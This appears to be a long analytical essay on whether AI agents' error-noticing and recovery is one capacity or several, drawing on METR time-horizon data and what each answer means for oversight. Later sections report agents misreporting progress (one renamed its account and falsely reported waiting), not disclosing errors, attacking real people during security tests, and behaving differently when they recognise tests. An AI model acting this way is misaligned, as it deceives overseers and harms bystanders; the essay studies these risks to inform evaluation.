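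In both cases, run length is roughly inversely proportional to the share of errors that become fatal, so how fast runs lengthen depends on how fast that share falls. If better training halved that share every four months, run length would double at the same steady pace, without a jump. A single capacity could therefore improve gradually for years, and it would produce a jump only if one advance eliminated most of the remaining fatal errors.

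The same model weakens Ord's inference. With r at 0.5 and b at 0.05, the risk of a fatal error settles at about 0.26 percent per step within a few steps. An agent that made errors on 0.26 percent of steps and never repaired them would have nearly the same success curve. So we can't tell from a constant risk whether an agent rarely makes errors or often makes them and recovers.

Ord's comparison with people is more suggestive. METR's human testers succeeded on about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. If their risk of failure were constant over time, they would have succeeded on about 6 percent of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20 percent. This may be because people are better than AI models at correcting earlier failures. But Ord points out that the testers also differed in ability, and the most able could account for most of the successes on long tasks even if each person's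 risk were constant.

### Errors that cluster

Both formulas assume that the risk of a new error is the same in every run. If errors are concentrated in certain runs, the success rate on long tasks is higher than p^N. Suppose half of an agent's runs contain no errors and the other half have an error rate of 2 percent per step. The average error rate is still 1 percent, but about half of 300-step tasks would succeed instead of 5 percent.

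Repeated attempts at the same task suggest that this kind of clustering is strong. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. If attempts were independent and depended only on the model and the task's length, all of a model's attempts at a task should have had the same outcome about 60 percent of the time, but they did so 83 percent of the time. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, cite a similar result for GPT-4o on retail tasks. It succeeded in 61 percent of single attempts, and all eight of its attempts at a task succeeded 25 percent of the time. If the attempts were independent, all eight would succeed only 2 percent of the time.

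A 50 percent time horizon therefore often means that a model reliably completes about half the tasks of that length and reliably fails the rest. Reliable failures look more like missing knowledge or skill than random slips. Repeating the same approach would not fix them, so the agent would have to replan.

Rahman and colleagues compared steps that followed correct steps with steps that followed wrong ones, and found that errors also cluster within a run. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models, mostly small or old, on artificial tasks. In long runs, the share of correct steps fell from 58 percent in the first third to 44 percent in the last. Mittal interprets this as the risk of error rising during the run, but accuracy would fall even if the risk of a new error stayed constant, because one unrepaired error can spoil many later steps. For example, with a 3 percent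 risk of a first error at each step and no recovery, accuracy over 30 steps would fall from 85 percent in the first ten to 46 percent in the last ten.

Another of Mittal's tasks gives better evidence of a rising risk. The agent had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87 percent of the time with 8 links. If the risk of failure per link were constant, it would have succeeded 76 percent of the time with 16, but it succeeded only 13 percent of the time. These results are noisy, and one model did better with 16 links than with 4. But if success does fall this steeply, a modest improvement that moved the drop from 12 links to 20 would make the agent likely to succeed with 16 links, where it now usually fails.

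### Three routes to a sudden change

If noticing errors and replanning is a single capacity, an advance in training that improved it across fields would produce a sudden change. Where agents get one chance to repair each error, raising the repair rate from 90 to 99 percent would make runs ten times as long in software, travel booking and research alike. Long tasks would become feasible in unrelated fields at about the same time, including fields where no test exposes an error. Training experiments so far give little sign of such wide transfer.

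Separate capacities could produce an equally sharp change if agents need all of them. Suppose recovery requires noticing an error, locating it, correcting it, replanning, and recognizing that the repair has worked. If each ability works half the time, independently of the others, all five work together 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵). If each improves to 90 percent, that rises to 59 percent (0.9⁵). The change is sharper still if only one ability is weak. If four already work 95 percent of the time and the last improves from 10 to 90 percent, recovery rises from 8 to 73 percent. Someone who looked only at completed tasks could easily mistake this one improvement for the arrival of a general capacity.

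*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* offers some support for this route, since knowing the error's location mainly helped the stronger models. The weaker ones presumably lacked other abilities too. But the multiplication exaggerates the effect when agents can skip a stage. Rahman and colleagues' software agents, for example, often solved the task without acknowledging their error.

Better feedback could also make runs suddenly longer without any change in the model. Suppose a company gives its agents a set of automatic tests, which raises r from 0.05 to 0.5 while q stays at 0.03 and b at 0.05. The mean run grows from 87 steps to 387. If the company instead adds a way to undo changes, which lowers b from 0.05 to 0.01, the mean run of an agent with r at 0.2 grows from 187 steps to 800. Either change could take effect in a day. The safe retries in *UndoBench* are a real example.

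But feedback helps only if agents use it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically occurred 18 percent of the way through a run. In 72 percent of the runs, the agents' own records contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88 percent of those runs no agent acted on the contradiction. The study excluded successful runs, where agents may have used such evidence well. But agents left it unused in about 60 failed runs, which suggests that new feedback would have to be hard to ignore, like a failing test that blocks the next step.

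The ability to undo changes has limits too. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agents to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the agents were following a faulty plan or policy and would probably have followed it again.

### Sudden scores and sudden abilities

An older dispute is about whether models gain abilities suddenly at all. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities that seemed absent in smaller models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these jumps were artefacts of all-or-nothing scoring, and that performance improved smoothly on measures that gave partial credit.

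The formula p^N shows how this can happen. If a model's accuracy per step rises from 90 to 99 percent, its chance of completing a 50-step task without an error rises from 0.5 percent to 61 percent. The score seems to jump even though the ability improves smoothly. The jump still matters to anyone who needs the whole task done. For example, an agent moving a company's accounts may replace weeks of work if it gets all 50 steps right, but may be useless to the company if it gets only 45 right.

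Kwa and colleagues checked whether their results depended on pass-or-fail scoring. When they gave partial credit, the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from about one hour to nearly two. Horizons still grew rapidly from model to model, although the researchers think partial credit overstates the growth.

### The record of time horizons

METR's measurements show fast but fairly steady growth. Between 2019 and early 2025, the time horizon of leading models rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. It doubled every 207 days on average, and an exponential curve fit the data well. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November 2026 the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. The rise from o3's horizon to a 40-hour week is about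 4.4 doublings and took roughly a year and a half.

Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth up to 2025 mainly to greater reliability and better reasoning, tool use and ability to adapt to mistakes. As part of the evidence, they sorted 63 failed runs by cause. The runs came from a late 2023 version of GPT-4 and from o1, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model.

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
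| Repeating an action that had failed | 12 | 2 |
| Giving up early or submitting work without checking it | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong calculation or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Poor plan or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The drop from 12 to 2 suggests that o1 was much better than GPT-4 at trying something new after a visible failure. The other rows don't show that o1 was worse in other ways, because its failures came from harder tasks and a fall in one category raises the share of the rest. If we leave out repeated actions, the mix of causes is fairly similar for the two models. Poor planning accounts for 21 percent of GPT-4's remaining failures and 20 percent of o1's, while giving up or failing to check accounts for 42 and 53 percent.

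Unchecked work and bad plans did not become rarer relative to faulty reasoning, though we might expect them to if one capacity for handling errors had driven the improvement. Models seem to have improved faster at responding to error messages than at checking their work unprompted, but 63 runs are few and the categories are broad.

### What the horizons measure

A sudden rise in the time horizon could also come from the tasks used to measure it. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the models' successes and compared it with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty hardly increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so a slight improvement in a model could raise its time horizon quickly across that range. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that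 horizons have grown exponentially, but they warn that longer tasks may include other ranges where difficulty rises unusually slowly or quickly.

Long tasks are also scarce. The task set that METR (2026) introduced in January has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes how this affected the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, compared with about 5 for Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true increase could have been very small or very large.

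In January, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. In March, she called that forecast much too conservative, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had at least sometimes solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. The work-week horizon reported in November supports her revision.

The length of a task also depends on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real problems from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. At that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer 40 hours might take an experienced maintainer between two and eight. The agents' success rates matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers' times.

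### Differences between kinds of work

If a single capacity for recovery determined how long agents could work, performance should decline similarly with task length across different kinds of work. Khanal and colleagues tested ten open models on 396 tasks and gave partial credit for completed parts. In software, the average score fell from 0.90 on tasks of up to 5 minutes to 0.44 on tasks of two hours or more. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

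This contrast is evidence against each model having a single run length, but not necessarily against a shared capacity. Khanal and colleagues point out that the time a person needs and the number of steps an agent needs can diverge between fields. A person may need hours to combine a large set of files that an agent can combine with one short program. The agent would then have few extra chances to make an error. Nguyen and Fithian cite other studies in which human time predicted AI success poorly, including one on understanding videos.

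Kwa and colleagues also scored METR's longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as unclear feedback or limited resources. Each additional feature lowered success by about 8 percentage points. Agents especially struggled to tell whether a solution was right when they had no easy way to check it. However, between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks under an hour rose by about 40 points in both the messier and the tidier groups. This is evidence of broad improvement, which could come from a shared capacity for handling errors or from better models in general. But no task had more than 8 of the 16 features, and the researchers estimate that writing a good research paper would have 9 to 15.

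*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that growth continued on some tasks while models remained weaker at work that needs judgement. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

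One explanation is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in code and mathematics. Developers would then be extending the length of tasks models can complete mainly in fields with good feedback during training, and the ability to catch errors might not carry over to other fields. The results could also reflect a general capacity for error-handling combined with poor judgement, since a model that can't distinguish useful test designs from useless ones can't detect that its own is useless. Low scores from a single round of testing also don't show how quickly performance on these tasks is improving.

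Horizons also appear much shorter in everyday work at AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared data from OpenAI and Google with projections based on METR's measurements. The projected horizon for leading models on September 1 was 26.7 hours at an 80 percent chance of success. Naam says this is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

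Part of this gap may come from requests that no agent could fulfil, an objection that Naam discusses. If 15 percent of requests were impossible, an agent would need to succeed on 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. Its 80 percent horizon would then be nearly four times shorter, assuming a constant risk of failure. If 20 percent were impossible, it would have no 80 percent horizon. Even a large gap could therefore reflect the requests more than agents' ability to recover. The data are still a reason not to assume that an agent with a week-long horizon on METR's tasks could work dependably in an office for a week.

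### Arguments for accelerating growth

Time horizons have grown about tenfold a year since 2024, up from threefold before, according to *METR Time Horizons*. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power and companies can no longer expand its use so fast. The doubling time reported in November 2026 was 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not yet appeared. Kwa and colleagues had also suggested that training models to act as agents might give only a temporary boost.

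Growth could speed up further if AI does more of the research that improves AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this at one company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can't easily check this conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

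Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that AI may automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating. The twofold increase rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would hold research back. A shortage could still limit research later, and some of the recent gains may have come because reinforcement learning made progress easier for a time.

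Faster research would shorten all three routes to long autonomous work. If the share of errors that become fatal halved every two months instead of every four, run length would still grow smoothly from one model to the next, but people would have half as long to adjust.

Another argument is that time horizons must eventually grow faster than any exponential curve. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI able to do everything expert humans can do, at the required success rate, would have an infinite horizon. If such a system is ever built, the horizon must rise without limit as its arrival date approaches. In the recovery formula, the mean run likewise becomes infinite when no error is fatal. Neither argument shows when this would happen, or that current growth is the start of it.

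Cotra's March essay suggests that agents with a finite time horizon might still be able to do work of almost any length. A one-hour debugging task is hard to divide among several people, but a project of many months usually consists of smaller pieces. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could divide up a project and others could complete the pieces. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project and because dividing it cleanly could itself take months.

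The benefit also depends on noticing bad pieces. Suppose a 690-step project consists of ten pieces of 69 steps. An agent that gets 99 percent of steps right has an even chance of completing each piece, so without checks it completes the project 0.1 percent of the time. If a perfect checker allows up to five independent attempts at each piece, the chance rises to 73 percent. But if all five attempts at a piece succeed or fail together, as METR's repeated runs often did, the chance remains 0.1 percent. The checker would detect every failure, but the agent would still have to find a different approach.

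## What each answer implies for overseeing AI agents

An agent that corrects its own errors leaves fewer for people to catch, but it can do much more work before anyone checks it. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists three kinds of oversight: testing models before release, monitoring them in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. If handling errors is a single capacity, overseers could use a few well-chosen tests to predict how an agent will handle errors in most kinds of work. If it is several skills, or depends mainly on feedback from outside the agent, they need more tests and different ones.

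### What makes an agent's work hard to oversee

During a long run, an agent's errors can do damage before anyone notices them. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A supervisor who read only those reports would have blamed the delay on a colleague and might never have learned about the renamed account.

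We know little about how well people oversee runs like this. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) acknowledges that the 17 software developers it studied gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made the results easier to review.

Agents also produce more records than people can read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The company found three cases after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. At one minute each, a person would need about 77 working years to review them. The wider search found nothing else as serious, but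 it relied on a model to judge similar models, and that model may miss the same errors they do.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin long before a failure reveals it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe how people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions stop paying attention to what they approve. Overseers also lose skills they no longer practise, so they may be less able to step in when an agent most needs help.

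Agents don't reliably report their errors either. In Dokme and colleagues' experiments, only one of the 12 models regularly told customers about its errors. An error that an agent fixes without reporting may do no harm, but overseers lose a clue about where the agent is weak. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied important choices that users never see, such as deleting saved data while tidying up. They asked eight language models to find such choices in records of real coding sessions, using only the part of each record from before the user objected. No model scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the three measures, even when software organized the evidence for it.

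Finally, faulty work can look finished. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each use a coding agent to write six short functions. The agent's code was correct for two functions, failed the automatic checks for two, and passed the checks but contained a silent defect for the other two. Although the researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality, participants missed 43 of the 71 silent defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

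A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that agents that repair their own visible failures have a drawback, because people would get fewer reminders to check.

People and agents also seem to miss the same errors. When nothing was visibly broken, Rahman and colleagues' agents caught the error in only about one run in seven. If agents miss six in seven of these silent errors, and people miss 61 percent of the ones agents miss, then about half go unnoticed by both. This estimate combines figures from quite different tasks and assumes that people and agents miss errors independently. Because both rely on visible failures, the true share could be higher.

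### If the capacity is single

If noticing errors and replanning were a single capacity, evaluators could test AI agents more efficiently by concentrating on a few fields where errors are easy to score. For example, if models' error-handling scores in software and bookkeeping correlated at 0.9, knowing a model's software score would reduce the uncertainty about its bookkeeping score to 44 percent of what it was (√(1 − 0.9²)). With a correlation of 0.5, the uncertainty would fall only to 87 percent.

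The danger is that an improvement could reach every field at once, including those where nobody has prepared for it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its assessment. Suppose evaluators raise the alarm when agents can complete tasks a quarter of the length they consider dangerous. They would have about seven months' notice at the doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November, but no notice if a single advance let agents complete tasks ten times as long.

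An early sign of a general capacity would be that new models catch more of their own silent errors, meaning those that trigger no error message, in several unrelated fields at once, including fields they weren't trained on. Evaluators should leave out errors that do trigger a message, because an agent that responds better to those may only have become better at using feedback. They should also limit the count to errors the model can fix once someone points them out. Otherwise, a model that knew more would seem to have become better at noticing. They would also need to count false alarms.

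This is feasible but takes a fair amount of data. Evaluators would need about 120 errors from each model in each field to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 15 to 30 percent in the share of errors caught. They would also need to collect these errors before release for the result to serve as a warning. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten working days before publishing its assessment in September, which leaves little time to build new tests.

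### If it is several skills

If noticing, locating and correcting errors and replanning improve separately, or improve separately in each field, agents will be able to work alone in some fields long before others. Recent evaluations show some of this unevenness. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 its 38 hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and the tasks were too easy to show the limit of its ability. On a more open-ended research task, however, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier model "on verifiable tasks", but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

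Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks, where a program can check the answer, and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents produced. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models. We would expect this kind of gap if error-handling were a set of separate skills, but it could also come from a general capacity combined with poor judgement.

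The main risk in this case is that good coding results make overseers too confident about an agent's other work. A company that has watched an agent write software unaided for a week, with tests to expose its errors, might then let it run the accounts for a week, where a wrong entry may produce no error message. Performance can differ even between closely related fields. Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at flagging faulty runs in Rahman and colleagues' terminal tasks than in their software tasks.

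Poor results can also mislead, because a model that is bad at judging philosophical arguments might still be able to work alone for days inside a computer network.

Each field would therefore need its own tests, with a separate score for each stage. Scoring four stages in ten fields, with 120 errors for each score, would take 4,800 errors per model. Current evaluations cover many subjects, but not in this much detail. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. It added a few tests of its own on open-ended research, a contest to train a small model quickly, and conceptual reasoning.

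A better early sign is how much an agent improves when it gets help with just one stage. Suppose an agent recovers from 10 percent of its bookkeeping errors unaided and 70 percent when told where they are. It then mostly lacks the ability to locate errors, and a single improvement in that skill could let it work alone. If the same hint raised recovery only to 12 percent, the agent would lack other skills as well. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* used such hints on desktop tasks, where they mainly helped the strongest models. Evaluators could repeat that design in each field and watch for hints to help each new model more than the last.

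### If recovery depends mainly on feedback

In this case, a score for the model alone would be a poor guide to how long an agent could work, because new tools could quickly change the agent's behaviour. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that scaffolding, the software around a model, remains a key factor in extending what AI systems can do.

That software can also fail by itself. Wang and colleagues examined 58 failed runs from one type of agent team. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent that directed the others, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. In most of these 26 runs, the dataset's human labellers blamed a different agent. Testing the model without its harness would not reveal this kind of failure.

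Giving an agent new permissions can matter as much as giving it new feedback. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that agents with internet access acted against real people in a small number of security tests. AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. The incidents show why evaluators need to test a model together with whatever it can access, although they were not about recovering from errors.

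Evaluators can separate the effects of the model and its tools by testing the old and new models with both the old and new tools. The recovery rates in this table are invented.

| | Old tools | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 50% |
| New model | 25% | 60% |

The new tools add 30 to 35 percentage points, while the new model adds 5 to 10. An evaluator who tested each new model only with the old tools would see an increase from 20 to 25 percent and miss most of the change.

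The early sign here is the gap between how well an agent recovers from errors with its current tools and with the best tools evaluators can build. If the gap is large, anyone who builds similar tools can get the improvement without waiting for a new model. Evaluators would also need to repeat their tests whenever the tools or permissions change.

Overseers would have more control in this case, since they could limit access, add tests or make actions reversible. But tests can miss errors. Sun and colleagues had a model plant 500 changes in software so that it no longer did what its documentation described but still passed all the existing tests. Better tests can let agents run longer while errors of this kind go unnoticed, and a passing check easily reassures people, as it did Dissanayake and colleagues' participants.

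### Whether organizations would slow things down

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organizations adapt. If they are right, even a sudden improvement in error-handling would not immediately lead to agents working unsupervised everywhere. A hospital would still have to rewrite its procedures and decide who answers for an agent's mistakes. Overseers would therefore have some time to respond, even if noticing errors and replanning were a single capacity.

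This protection is weakest where agents already have broad access, because a company can replace one model with another without reorganizing anything. AI developers can also use their own new models before anyone else. Organizations that are slow to adopt agents may be as slow to improve their oversight. Kapoor and colleagues themselves want institutions to reform, and they consider society's resilience to AI failures the most neglected defence.

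### Would better error-noticing make AI safer?

One argument in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, is that models need more human-like metacognition. Researchers increasingly use models to help with alignment research, where plausible but wrong arguments can be very hard to spot. A model that checked its reasoning would make fewer of them, and might be less inclined to agree with whatever the user believes.

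Metacognition might also make a model's behaviour more consistent. People often feel an urge to do something they would regret, and stop themselves. Similarly, a model about to cheat on a test might notice that cheating conflicts with its instructions and most of its training. A model with long-term memory might notice that it had picked up a goal it would otherwise reject. But even on this argument, metacognition would not give a model good values, and it would make a model with bad values more competent at pursuing them.

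It also assumes that a model will act on what it notices, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. The paper examines a security test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were simulated. Better error-noticing might have caught this mistake. But the model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Patients with goal neglect similarly disregard rules they can recite.

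The main argument on the other side is that agents that are better at catching errors will do more work without supervision. Suppose an organization's agents do 1,000 tasks a month, 10 percent of the results contain an error, and reviewers check every result but miss 61 percent of the errors, so about 61 get through. If the agents get better at noticing errors and the error rate falls to 2 percent, the organization may give them 10,000 tasks a month. Reviewers still have time to check only 1,000, so they miss about 12 errors in those, and another 180 get through in the tasks nobody checks. The number of undetected errors about triples, even though each task is less than a third as likely to end with one.

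That could still be a good trade if the errors are minor, since people would also have made errors in the additional work, but not if a few of the errors were disastrous. Much depends on whether agents report the errors they catch. If an agent repairs an error without telling anyone, overseers don't learn about it and have a reason to check less often. Admitting an error and fixing it were separate behaviours in Dokme and colleagues' experiments, so developers could train and test reporting directly instead of expecting it to improve along with recovery.

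### Agents that recognize tests

Overseers also depend on agents behaving in tests as they do in ordinary use. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines an AI system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended, including whether it is making mistakes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening while agents take on longer tasks with more autonomy.

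A model that is good at noticing its own errors may also be good at recognizing tests, since both involve spotting something that doesn't fit. If a customer's details contradict each other, the agent may have misread a file, or someone may have invented the customer for a test. Whether the two abilities usually occur together is an open question. They did not in the AISI incident, where Claude Mythos 5 was quick to suspect a simulation but slow to notice that its reasons were bad.

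Recognizing a test matters for oversight if it changes what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's examination of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal workings during behavioural tests. In 43 percent of the transcripts, Anthropic found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a specific choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic does not report whether these choices made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

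Without that information, a model can seem to improve when it has only become better at recognizing tests. If a model misbehaved in 10 percent of situations it took to be real and never when it recognized a test, then

misbehaviour in tests = (1 − share of tests recognized) × 10 percent

Testers would see misbehaviour in 6.8 percent of tests if the model recognized 32 percent of them, 5.7 percent if it recognized 43 percent, and 1 percent if it recognized 90 percent, even though its behaviour outside tests would be the same in all three cases. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether models newer than Claude Mythos 5 behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested.

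The bias can also go in the other direction, because a model that believes its victims are simulated may behave worse than if it thought they were real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still treat bad behaviour in such cases as important evidence of an alignment failure, partly because the model may be wrong about what is simulated.

Tests may overstate how well an agent handles errors, because an agent that suspects it is being tested may check its work more carefully than usual. Evaluators can measure this effect by giving the agent an obviously artificial version and a realistic version of the same task, then comparing what share of its own errors it catches in each. If it caught 60 percent in the artificial version and 30 percent in the realistic one, the 30 percent figure would be the better guide to how long it could safely work alone.
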